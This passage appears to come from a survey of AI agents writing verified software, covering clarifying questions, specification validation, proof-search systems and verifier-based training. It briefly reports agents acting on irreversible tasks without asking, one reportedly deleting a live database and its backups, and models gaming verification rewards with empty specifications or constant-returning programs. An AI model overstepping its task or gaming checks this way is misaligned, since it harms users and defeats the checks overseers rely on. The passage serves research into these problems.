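| Trinh and colleagues, databases | GPT-5.4 | near 0% | 17% | 86% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 9% | 69% |
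| Trinh and colleagues, software | GPT-5.4 | near 0% | 1% | 67% |

In both tests, getting answers helps the agents a great deal, but they still do much worse than with full information. Trinh and colleagues' scores are much lower, partly because they kept only tasks on which guessing almost always fails. An agent also has to resolve every gap to succeed, though each result counts the best of three attempts. Li and colleagues told their agents to clarify important details, and their simulated client also answered broad questions. Their figures therefore show how well agents ask when told to, but give little evidence of whether they would ask without being told.

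The strongest models did better on the Upwork jobs, with GPT-6 Astra completing 67 per cent and Claude Opus 5 completing 63 per cent. Even so, across the nine models tested, the client had fully explained an average of only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements when the agents stopped asking questions. The agents could sometimes infer the rest from partial answers and the files supplied, but they later gave wrong answers on 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

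Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask better questions by rewarding it for finding gaps in instructions and avoiding irrelevant questions. The model also completed more tasks, and training on either database or software tasks helped with the other. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information most affect success and bases its training on the results.

### When a question is worth asking

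An agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from asking. Assuming that the answer would settle the matter, this means asking when p × L > c, where p is the probability that the guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the loss from asking. If the shop owner's agent is 90 per cent sure that she wants the list in its present order, the question is not worth her time, because she can sort the list herself in a few seconds. If the agent is equally sure that it should match records by email, but is about to delete the other records permanently, it should ask.

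Current agents do not seem to weigh the loss in this way. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old files or undoing a release, each worded in 32 ways. The agents, which could act without confirmation, acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0 per cent when it would have affected a shared or live system and been impossible to undo.

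The agents often guessed badly. In runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 68 per cent of the time when the instruction named its target exactly, but 9 per cent of the time with the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The agents changed the wrong thing or went further than they should have in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs, depending on the agent. Ji and colleagues tested mostly smaller models, so the strongest agents may do better. They also recount a 2026 case in which an agent that was supposed to work on a test system reportedly deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS.

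Questions also interrupt people, and someone who faces too many will stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Perhaps most of those requests were sensible, but Anthropic has cited approval fatigue as a reason for letting the agent act with fewer confirmations. Still, people seem to welcome good questions. In user studies for *Curiosity by Design* (2025), participants strongly preferred a coding assistant trained to ask about vague requests over ordinary assistants.

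The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that information about the goal of a long task lost nearly all its value once the agent had done 10 per cent of the work. Information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking for any kind of clarification made the agent perform worse than if it had never asked. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when agents alternated between asking questions and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26 per cent of the jobs that way, compared with 49 per cent when it asked everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may confuse assumptions they have since abandoned with the current requirements.

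This is compatible with Trinh and colleagues' finding that agents have to explore before they can see most gaps, because an agent can explore before it starts the real work. It can read the code, inspect the data and run trial programs on a copy, and then ask its questions. For choices that are not worth a question, it can state its guess along with the result, for example "I matched customers by email and kept the newest record". The CONTRA group has built an add-on for Claude Code that reports decisions of this kind for the user to confirm.

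### Answers that nobody has yet

An agent's questions can only draw out what the person knows. The shop owner may not know whether Raj Nair and Ann Lee, who share an email address, are two customers or one who changed her name. The owner would have to contact them to find out.

She may also never have thought about which record to keep, in which case she may choose whichever option the agent mentions first. The agent can then write a precise specification from her answer, but the answer doesn't reflect a preference she already had. She might choose differently after seeing the shortened list.

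The experiments cannot measure this problem, because they fix the right answers before the conversation starts. Trinh and colleagues accept a gap only if there is one correct way to fill it. Li and colleagues give their simulated client the complete requirements, using the final version where the real client had changed their mind. The nearest evidence comes from the real conversations behind Li and colleagues' tasks. When clients added requirements after the initial request, on average 69 per cent of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation. For those that came up later, the timing does not show whether the client had forgotten to mention the requirement or had formed it only on seeing the work.

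An agent can make such preferences easier to form and to change. It can show the owner the result on a copy of her list before it changes the original, and keep the removed records in case she wants them back.

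## Can AI systems turn an informal request into the right formal specification?

Once the shop owner has answered the agent's questions, the agent has to write what she wants as a specification. Because her wishes are not a formal text, no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches them, as Lahiri (2024) concludes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization*. Writing her intent in a second formal language wouldn't help, because someone would then have to show that the second text matches what she wants.

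In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm made the same distinction between *verification*, which is building the product right, and *validation*, which is building the right product. A proof checker does only verification. For validation, people have to collect evidence that a specification is right or wrong, and they can automate much of this work.

### From single tests to complete specifications

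In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri argues that this step will determine whether AI makes software more reliable or only more abundant. AI-written code often looks right even when it does something the user didn't want, and people who no longer read the code need something else to check it against. He defines *intent formalization* as automatically translating what a user wants into formal specifications that a machine can check. These can be much simpler than a full Dafny contract, as the following range of specifications for a list-sorting program shows.

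| Kind of specification | Example | How a machine uses it | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | [3, 1, 2] must give [1, 2, 3] | runs the program | the one tested |
| Code contract | an executable check that the output is in order | runs the check each time the program runs | those that occur in use |
| Logical contract | for every list, the output is in order and rearranges the input | proves it with a verifier | all |
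| Domain-specific language | a complete description in a specialized notation | generates the program from it | all |

Lahiri recommends starting with a few quick tests at the points where a model is likely to misread the request, and writing full specifications only where the software needs the reliability they provide. He has some evidence for each level of specification. In a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. A system called 3DGen translated the published descriptions of 20 network formats into a specialized notation, and other software used that notation to generate proved programs for reading messages in those formats.

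Seven in eight of the Java bugs went undetected, and Lahiri concedes that most of the evidence comes from small, self-contained functions. It isn't clear what a postcondition for a machine learning system would look like. Lahiri considers validation the main bottleneck, since only the user can say whether a specification is correct. He therefore proposes measuring the quality of specifications indirectly, by what they accept and reject.

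### Four wrong ways to sort three numbers

Suppose a user wants to sort lists of numbers from smallest to largest. For the input [3, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 3], but four faulty programs return [], [0, 0, 0], [1, 2, 2] and [3, 1, 2]. The table shows which outputs each of three possible postconditions accepts. "In order" means that no number is smaller than the one before it.

| Output | In order | In order and of the same length | In order and a rearrangement of the input |
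|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [0, 0, 0] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 2, 2] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 2] | rejects | rejects | rejects |

A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct output, and *complete* if it rejects every wrong one. All three postconditions are sound, but only the last is complete. (The theory of interactive proofs uses these words the other way round.)

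Lahiri's group turned the definitions into measurements that need only tests, so they work before anyone has written the program. A specification S is sound on a set of tests if S(i, o) is true for every input i and its correct output o. To measure completeness, they replace the correct outputs with wrong ones and compute

completeness = wrong outputs that S rejects / wrong outputs tried.

The three postconditions score 1/4, 2/4 and 4/4.

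A verifier can prove that a correct sorting program's output is in order. But this property guarantees very little, because a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how a proof can give unwarranted assurance about a program. The weakest postcondition in Dafny is `ensures true`, which every output satisfies.

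Experts can overlook gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it because it doesn't require every element that is in both lists to be in the result. In the same evaluation, automatic measurements found three wrongly labelled specifications and two with copying errors, all of which the human labellers had missed.

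A postcondition that is too strong is usually noticed because the proof fails. For example, if "in order" required each number to be larger than the one before, the specification would still classify all five outputs in the table correctly. But for the input [2, 1, 2] it would reject the correct output [1, 2, 2], so no program could meet the specification. A postcondition that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nobody gets a warning. With preconditions, the danger is requiring too much of the input. Under `requires false`, no input is allowed, so every program meets the specification.

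### What each check can miss

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that developers of specification-writing systems often use substitutes for correctness, such as whether a specification compiles or resembles a reference. All the postconditions above would compile. The following checks test what a specification means.

*Test cases* are the simplest way to check a specification. In Dafny, a tester can write a call to the sorting method with the input [3, 1, 2] and assert that the result is [1, 2, 3]. Dafny uses only the method's specification when it checks a call, so it can prove the assertion only if the specification is strong enough. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used assertions like this to mark specifications that students wrote with and without AI help. Tests miss cases their author didn't think of, such as a list with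 a repeated number, like [2, 1, 2]. A completeness score, the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects, also depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. If the tester tried only [] and [3, 1, 2], the specification "in order and of the same length" would score 2/2, even though it accepts the wrong output [1, 2, 2].

Deliberately altered programs can reveal weaknesses in a specification without anyone having to think of wrong outputs. A tool makes a small change to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) presents such a tool, with 40 kinds of alteration, and applies it to 794 real Dafny programs. Amaral examined some of the surviving alterations by hand and found five weak specifications, or about one per 241 lines of code.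 The inspection was necessary because some alterations don't affect what a program does. *DafnyCert* (2026) automates this step by searching for an altered program that still verifies and a permitted input on which its output differs from the original's.

Such a pair proves that the specification leaves the output open, which its author may have intended. For example, a program that returns the position of a largest element may return either position when two elements tie. The method also starts from an existing program. If the program's author and the specification's author misread the request in the same way, no alteration will reveal the mistake.

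In *back-translation*, a model puts the formal specification into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with what the user asked for. Amster and colleagues tested a contract that was supposed to specify removing the front element of an array. The back-translation described a result with "all elements except the last one", which made the error obvious.

In their tool, one model describes the specification without access to the request, which could otherwise influence the description. A second model compares that description with the request, without access to the specification. They tested this on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text, about a third of them harmless rewrites that a judge should accept. The score is the average of the percentage of good pairs accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs rejected, so accepting everything would score 50.

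| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares request and specification | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Back-translation with the same list | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

On Dafny, back-translation still missed about 5 per cent of the faulty pairs and rejected 8 per cent of the good ones. When the researchers showed the request to the describing model, the tool caught fewer faulty pairs in every language, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The benefit depends on the judge, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91 and 95 by comparing the two texts directly, and with the list it did about as well as a version of the tool. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on Lean statements written by a model, in which direct comparison clearly beat back-translation.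 They made their own faulty pairs by deliberately damaging short texts, so the faults may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

Back-translation can't fill a gap in the request. If the shop owner never mentioned which record to keep, the request contains nothing on that point to compare with the back-translation. When a person does the comparing, the check also depends on whether they understand the back-translation, which is a problem of explanation.

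To check a specification by proving equivalence, a second author writes another specification from the same request, and a prover tries to show that the two accept exactly the same outputs for every input. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong or the request was ambiguous. *Re:Form* (2025) uses a looser comparison, ranking a specification higher if it has a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition. But its reference specifications came from the language model Claude, so a high rank shows agreement with Claude's specifications, which may not match the task.

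Equivalence is also hard to prove. The CLEVER benchmark requires such proofs, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) attributes the benchmark's very low success rates to this extra burden. When a proof attempt fails, it is often unclear whether the specification was wrong or the prover too weak. Even after a successful proof, both specifications may contain the same mistake. Two models that both take "remove duplicates" to mean "keep one copy of each number" will write equivalent specifications, and both will be wrong for a user who wanted to remove every copy of any repeated number.

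*Proving expected consequences* means trying to prove something that should follow from the specification. One example is the lemma in Dafny's test file that only one number can be the largest of a list. The corresponding lemma for sorting, that each list has only one correct output, fails if the postcondition is only "in order", since both [] and [0, 0, 0] satisfy it. The lemma succeeds for "in order and a rearrangement", but it would also succeed for a specification that sorts from largest to smallest. To catch that error, someone has to think to prove that the smallest number comes first. A specification that contradicts itself passes every such check, because everything follows from a contradiction, so its author also has to confirm that some output satisfies it.

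### How well models translate requirements

In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) gave models single sentences about Java code to translate. One sentence states that if the index is valid, the value at that index after an insertion will be the inserted element. A translation that requires the index to be less than the length of the list leaves out adding an element at the end, even though it looks reasonable.

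Their system, Monty, works as follows:

1. A language model writes five candidate translations.
2. Monty tests each candidate against the code, to see whether it is true of what the program does.
3. A model translates each candidate back into English and compares it with the original sentence clause by clause. Monty drops candidates with low scores.
4. Monty keeps the best candidate that is true of the code and the best one that is false.
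5. If both exist, it shows the user a concrete case on which they differ, such as inserting an empty value, and asks whether the intended statement holds there.

Monty keeps the candidate that is false of the code because the code may have a bug. A system that looked only for true statements about buggy code would replace the user's correct requirement with a description of the bug.

The researchers compared the results with 541 known translations. The table shows how often the model's first attempt was right, how often Monty's final choice was right, and how often Monty was right when it gave an answer.

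| Sentences | Model | First attempt | Final choice | When it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 written by a model | GPT-oss | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| 39 written by a person | GPT-oss | 74% | 85% | 87% |
| 66 deliberately wrong or misleading | GPT-oss | 55% | 58% | 61% |
| 66 deliberately wrong or misleading | Qwen2.5-Coder | 17% | 8% | 23% |

On a sample of 96 sentences, Claude Opus 4.8 got 91 per cent right at the first attempt and GPT-5.5 got 89 per cent, so stronger models need less help. GPT-5.5 with Monty was right in 96 per cent of the cases it answered.

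The poor results on wrong sentences are more worrying, because a user who misunderstands the code may write a false sentence about it. A faithful translation would also be false, which would alert her. But Liu and colleagues conclude that models tend to write statements that look valid. The back-translation score is also a weak signal on its own. It achieved 0.66 across all the test sets, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfectly separating right from wrong translations gets 1. Questions to the user played little part because Monty had a useful one to ask in only nine of the 416 main cases.

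Requirements about the order of events are harder to formalise. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic, which has symbols for "always", "next" and "eventually". In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. Their system helps models small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It finds similar examples that have already been translated, forces the output to follow the grammar of the logic and returns error messages. On 70 requirements, the best of four models improved from 68.5 to 78.6 per cent correct, and the weakest from 7 to 40 per cent.

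The stored examples contributed a lot to this. On 36 difficult requirements from earlier research, the best model scored 75 per cent, but 15 of the 36 had the same structure as a stored example. Without the overlapping examples, the score fell to 50 per cent, or 64 per cent if any plausible reading counted as correct. The examples also determined how the system read ambiguous requirements. It took "whenever a and b do not hold" to mean either "neither holds" or "they do not both hold", depending on which example it retrieved. A company could use this to apply its own conventions consistently, but the person who wrote the requirement would never learn that the system had chosen between two readings.

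LTLGuard also has a solver check whether requirements contradict one another. Andresel and colleagues entered three:

- Every request must be granted.
- Requests will not be granted.
- Some request will be made.

The solver found the contradiction. It needed the last requirement to do so, because a system that never receives a request satisfies the other two. When the researchers reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "no request is ever made". The solver again reported a contradiction, this time because of the translation error. Such a check can't detect a mistranslation that is consistent with the other requirements.

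In practice, engineers often begin with a whole document. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of three robot scenarios, such as delivering coffee. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to extract the requirements, decide which ones a formal model could express, and translate those into queries for a verification tool.

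The system missed 28 of the 71 requirements that the researchers had listed by hand, including limits on battery charge and human fatigue in one scenario. It also added plausible requirements that weren't in the text, such as a safe following distance. In the translation step, 96 per cent of the queries compiled, but only 35 per cent matched the researchers' own queries exactly. Including those that a language model rated as equivalent raised the figure to 78 per cent. The researchers say they used Gemini 3.1 Pro for all their experiments, so it apparently rated its own translations.

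The 78 per cent also leaves out errors that carry over from one step to the next, because Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each step separately on correct, handmade input. A system that started from the document would probably do worse. The missing requirements are especially hard to catch, because checking each formula individually cannot reveal that a requirement, such as the limit on battery charge, has no formula.

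### Can people recognize a wrong specification?

Since only the user knows what she wants, many proposals end with a person approving the specification. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten short functions, each with a postcondition written by a language model. The programmers had to assume that each function was correct and decide whether the postcondition described it accurately.

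The programmers recognized 74 per cent of the correct postconditions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. They felt equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better. In the most extreme example, the function returns the elements two lists have in common, and only 10 per cent of the programmers noticed that the postcondition fails when an element occurs twice in the first list.

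These programmers therefore approved 74 per cent of the correct postconditions and 51 per cent of the incorrect ones, so their approval is weak evidence that a postcondition is correct. If 90 per cent of a model's postconditions were correct, then at these rates about 93 per cent of the approved ones would be correct.

Comments explaining the postconditions did not improve the programmers' judgement overall. Comments that left out part of a postcondition led to worse judgements than exact comments did, and made people more confident than having no comment. The experiment may understate what careful reviewers can do, since the participants spent about two minutes on each question and most had little at stake. They also judged postconditions against finished code, whereas a user would judge them against what she wants the software to do.

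In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. The specifications seemed clear and accurate to the students, but such impressions can be mistaken, because the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues were also confident about the specifications they got wrong.

People seem to do better with concrete examples, like the sample inputs and outputs that helped TiCoder's users judge AI-written code. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging postconditions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided a postcondition was wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it, usually to confirm a suspicion. A tool could supply such an example to people who don't suspect anything. For instance, it could show a user that the specification allows sorting [3, 1, 2] to return an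 empty list and ask whether that is acceptable, instead of asking her to approve "in order".

### When one model writes both the specification and the proof

A model that writes its own specification and then proves that its program meets it may, deliberately or not, write a specification that is too easy to meet. If the model has misunderstood the request, the specification and the program will contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will not reveal it.

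*SpecRL* (2026) explains that during training, an empty specification that verifies can earn a model a higher reward than a meaningful attempt that fails, so the model may learn to prefer empty ones. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for `ensures true` or `requires false`, but this rule catches only specifications that are obviously empty. A model can also exploit weak specifications that it did not write. In an experiment described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the specification for a task called Cowbell Packing required only that the result not be negative, and the model learned to satisfy trivial requirements like this with programs that return a constant.

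The simplest remedy is to settle the specification before the model starts and not let the model change it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) always gives the model a finished specification, which it must return unchanged. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) likewise blocks models from replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`. This prevents the model from making its task easier, but the quality of the specification still depends on whoever wrote it. According to Amster and colleagues, the vericoding team read its own specifications and found about a tenth of them too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the original task.

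An independent author, a person or another model, can write the specification from the request without seeing the program. This makes it harder to tailor a weak specification to the program. It gives less protection against misreadings of the request, because models trained on similar text probably make similar assumptions, so agreement between two models is only weak evidence that both are right. Disagreement between independent authors is still useful evidence that something is wrong.

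Adversarial tests look for loopholes in a specification. AlphaVerus, a system described by Amster and colleagues, tries to write a trivial program that meets the specification, and treats success as a sign that the specification is too weak. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies mechanical and adversarial checks to specifications for 500 real problems in Python projects, each with a known solution. It also tests models on these problems, and identifies writing the specification as the main obstacle to proved code. Adversarial tests work well against nearly empty specifications, but they can miss one that has no loopholes and describes the wrong task, such as sorting from largest to smallest when the user wanted the reverse.

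A person has to catch that error, but the experiment with 86 programmers suggests that asking the user to approve the formal text is a poor safeguard. It would be more sensible to combine the remedies by having an independent model write the specification, an adversary search for surprising outputs that it allows, and the user decide whether those outputs are acceptable. The user should also see some ordinary examples, such as [3, 1, 2] becoming [3, 2, 1], because a specification can be wrong without allowing any output that an adversary would flag as surprising.

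## How does an AI system produce a program and a proof that a machine accepts?

Once the specification is settled and the model cannot change it, a machine can judge every attempt to meet it. AI systems that write proved software use this by repeating a simple loop:

1. A language model writes the program, the proof or both.
2. Software confirms that the model has left the specification alone and has not used a command that skips part of the proof.
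3. The verifier or proof assistant checks the submission, and either accepts it or returns errors and unproved goals.
4. The model revises its work using this feedback.

The loop ends when the checker accepts the proof or the system reaches its limit on time or model calls. If it reaches the limit first, the program may still be correct.

### A Fibonacci program that fails twice

*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop with a function that lists the first n Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). Each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The function is written in the programming language Rust, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, checks it. GPT-4o received the function with its specification and had to supply the proof.

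The specification defines the sequence by the rule fibo(n) = fibo(n − 2) + fibo(n − 1), starting from 0 and 1. A program that followed this definition literally would make almost six billion calls to compute fibo(46). The function is much faster because it keeps the earlier numbers in a list. In simplified notation:

```
fib = [0, 1]
i = 2
while i < n:
    append fib[i-1] + fib[i-2] to fib
    i = i + 1
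```

The function stores each number in 32 bits, so no number can exceed 2^31 − 1. The precondition therefore requires fibo(n) to be less than 2^31. The proof has to show that the loop produces the same numbers as the definition and that none of them exceeds this limit.

| Attempt | What Verus reported | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invariant "the list has length n" is false before the loop | Delete it, since the list starts with two entries and grows |
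| 2 | The addition may exceed the limit, and the invariant "entry j equals fibo(j)" may fail after a pass | State the limit, and add a lemma that the sequence never decreases |
| 3 | The loop is correct, but the lemma has no proof | Prove the lemma |

The second repair needed an idea. The precondition limits only fibo(n), whereas the loop computes fibo(i) for smaller values of i. A person can see that the earlier numbers must also be small enough, but the solver had no such fact to work with. The model supplied it as a *lemma*, a helper statement with its own proof: if i ≤ n, then fibo(i) ≤ fibo(n). The limit then follows:

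fib[i−1] + fib[i−2] = fibo(i − 1) + fibo(i − 2) = fibo(i) ≤ fibo(n) < 2^31.

Two more repairs proved the lemma by *induction*, which derives each case from a smaller one. If fibo(i) ≤ fibo(n − 1), it is enough to show that fibo(n − 1) ≤ fibo(n). This holds because fibo(n) is the sum of fibo(n − 1) and fibo(n − 2), and fibo(n − 2) is never negative. The case n = 1 needs a separate proof, but only that 0 ≤ 1.

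The specification has a gap that none of these repairs would reveal. Its postcondition covers only the entries from position 2 onwards, so a function that returned 7, 7, 1, 2, 3 would also satisfy it.

### What the model has to supply

Besides loop invariants and the occasional lemma, an automated verifier may need *assertions*, which are intermediate facts that help the solver. Researchers removed such annotations from the 782 programs in DafnyBench so that models could put them back, but Dafny verifies 27 per cent of the programs without them.

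In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model must choose the right tactic for each step and often give the exact name of a library lemma. In a 2025 benchmark for proved programs, which included Dafny, Verus and Lean, the success rate was lowest in Lean, at 27 per cent.

Verifiers also differ in how much detail a proof must include. Verus omits some facts from its automatic reasoning to save time, so the model has to state them. For example, in a program that counts the digits in a text, the model must assert that removing the last of the first i characters leaves the first i − 1. Models also make mistakes because of small differences between ordinary Rust and the notation Verus uses in proofs.

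Proof assistants give more useful feedback, as de Moura argued. After each tactic, Lean shows what remains to be proved, so the model can tell whether the step helped. Verus identifies the annotation that failed, but Yang and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a revision had brought the whole proof closer to completion.

The best models can now handle the extra writing that Lean requires for small programs. In the 2025 benchmark, nine models together solved about a quarter of the 189 Lean tasks from the Verina collection. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) gave these tasks to ordinary coding agents built on four newer models, and every agent solved all 189. The paper also argues that solver-based tools struggle when a program's correctness depends on difficult mathematics.

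### Copying how experts repair proofs

AutoVerus, the system that proved the Fibonacci program, is an earlier design that uses human expertise to make up for a weaker model. Yang and colleagues interviewed several of Verus's creators and learned that experts write a rough proof, run Verus, choose an error and repair it, rather than trying to write a perfect proof at once. AutoVerus does this in three phases.

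The model writes five sets of loop invariants. AutoVerus ranks them by how many functions Verus can verify and how many errors remain, and then tries to combine them. In one example, the best set lacked an upper limit on a number and another set lacked the length of a list, but Verus could verify the program when the two sets were combined.

Second, four agents look for common mistakes, such as not repeating a precondition inside the loop. Third, about ten repair agents each handle one type of error, following instructions written by experienced Verus users. AutoVerus deals with possible overflows early because Verus doesn't check a loop's invariants while the loop's body contains one. This is why a single repair removed both errors from the second Fibonacci attempt.

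AutoVerus proved 137 of 150 small Rust programs. GPT-4o proved 67 when the researchers simply asked it for proofs, even with more time and more calls.

### Searching libraries and trying several proofs

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis from MIT, shows that a newer model does not need most of this advice. Yao gave GPT-5.4 specifications for 423 Lean programs and asked it to write both code and proof. Yao started with the simple loop from the 2025 benchmark. The model had up to five attempts, did no reasoning before answering, and saw only its latest failed attempt and the errors. It succeeded on 24.6 per cent of the tasks.

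Yao then let the model reason, keep the whole conversation and search Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines, for useful lemmas. The success rate rose to 60.3 per cent within ten calls and 95.0 per cent within 50. The model submitted only about three and a half proofs per task on average and made roughly five searches for each one, so more frequent checking does not explain the gain at ten calls. Yao introduced the three changes together, so the experiment does not show how much library search contributed.

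GPT-5.4 progressed unevenly on the 62 hardest tasks, which involve the large-number arithmetic used in cryptography. It solved 20 of them within 20 calls and 42 within 30 calls. Yao suspects that the model tends to keep extending its first strategy and succeeds only after it tries a different one.

*Tree search* can avoid getting stuck like this by keeping several unfinished proofs and repeatedly choosing which to extend. DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of a system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, uses a trained network to guide this choice. In Yao's version, a parent agent proposes strategies, sends other agents to try them and decides which results to build on.

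| Method, with GPT-5.4 | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | Hardest tasks, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with reasoning and library search | 60.3% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 87.1% |
| Tree search that passes on partial proofs | 43.7% | 58.9% | 67.8% | 32.3% |
| Tree search that passes on whole conversations | 56.5% | 83.2% | 88.2% | 72.6% |

The first tree search did badly because each new agent received the partial proof but not the library searches behind it, and so repeated them. Passing on the whole conversation helped a great deal. On the hardest tasks, this second version was slightly ahead of the single agent after 10 and 20 calls, but then fell behind. Yao attributes this to the parent's decisions interrupting the long, continuous work that difficult proofs require. Tree search therefore did no better overall than a well-equipped single agent, at least with this model and these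 tasks.

### Splitting a proof among agents

The Fibonacci proof needed one lemma, but a long proof may need dozens. Many recent systems write a list of lemmas with their proofs left blank, try to prove each one separately, and split any they can't prove into smaller lemmas. Splitting makes sense if the lemma is true but too hard to prove in one go, but it wastes computation if the lemma is false or belongs to a plan that cannot work.

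Li and colleagues tested lemma splitting on 100 advanced algebra problems. With Claude Fable 5, an ordinary coding agent solved 77 and the splitting system solved 76. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary agent solved 70 and the splitting system solved 72.

Their own system, Maestro, splits lemmas too, but it gives agents separate roles:

- Provers work on individual lemmas. If they fail, they report what they tried, what fact seems to be missing and any counterexample they have found.
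- Planners divide a difficult lemma into smaller ones, and a judge rejects plans that merely move the difficulty elsewhere.
- Explorers look for an entirely different approach.
- Implementers write the program, when the task includes one, and test it.

A coordinator receives all the reports and can change any part of the plan. On one algebra problem, two lemmas failed because of an early choice of curve. The coordinator chose a simpler curve and discarded 22 lemmas that depended on the old one, including 19 that agents had already proved. The proof was complete 1.4 hours later. Maestro proved 91 of the 100 algebra problems with Claude Fable 5 and 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that most of the gain came from diagnosing failures and changing the plan.

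The gain on software was smaller, partly because the ordinary agents left little room for improvement. On 77 tasks based on well-known algorithms, they solved 69 to 71 and Maestro solved 75 or 76, with one run per task. On 600 proof obligations from existing verified projects, the number proved by Maestro and by the ordinary agents differed by at most one with each of the three strongest models.

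In one of the algorithm tasks, a proof attempt revealed an error that testing had missed. The program had to use a standard method called push–relabel to calculate how much can flow through a network. Claude Opus 5 wrote the textbook algorithm, which passed all the tests. Attempts to prove some lemmas then failed, and an agent found a network on which the program violated its specification. The coordinator returned this counterexample to the implementer, and Maestro proved the revised program correct.

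However, the specification treated a connection that appears twice in the input differently from the textbook definition. The failed proof showed that the program and the specification did not match, but not which one the user would want to change. Maestro always changes the program because it treats the specification as fixed.

### Using the checker to train a model

All these systems improve how an already trained model works. Developers can also use the checker to train the model by reinforcement learning, as Amit and colleagues did for computing greatest common divisors.

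*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* notes that such training usually relies on a method called GRPO or a variant of it. GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose Dafny accepts two of eight attempts. If an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each accepted attempt a score of about +1.7 and each rejected attempt about −0.6. Training then makes attempts like those with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

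If Dafny rejects all eight attempts, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a serious problem for proofs because an attempt that lacks only one invariant earns the same reward as nonsense. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can sometimes solve. They can also let the model respond to errors during training, as in the multi-turn experiments with Dafny in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

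Programs are harder to reward properly than greatest common divisors, because a model can earn rewards for trivial programs when the specification is weak. In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) wrote that reinforcement learning for verified code was underexplored because it lacked a well-defined reward.

### Manufacturing verified programs

Models learn to program from vast amounts of public code, but very little of it comes with proofs. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) reported fewer than 500 Verus-verified Rust files on GitHub. Dafny is older than Verus, but public Dafny projects are still far rarer than those in ordinary languages, and many contain unfinished proofs.

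Most programmers have little reason to write proofs, since code is useful without a proof and writing one takes time and special skills. Existing proofs can also be hard to reuse. Yang and colleagues tried to extract small examples from large Verus projects, but failed because the parts depended too much on one another.

Bakšys and colleagues therefore built a system, ATLAS, that manufactures examples. It starts from about 12,800 programming contest problems that already have tests and solutions in Python, and works as follows:

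1. A language model writes a Dafny specification and test cases for the problem.
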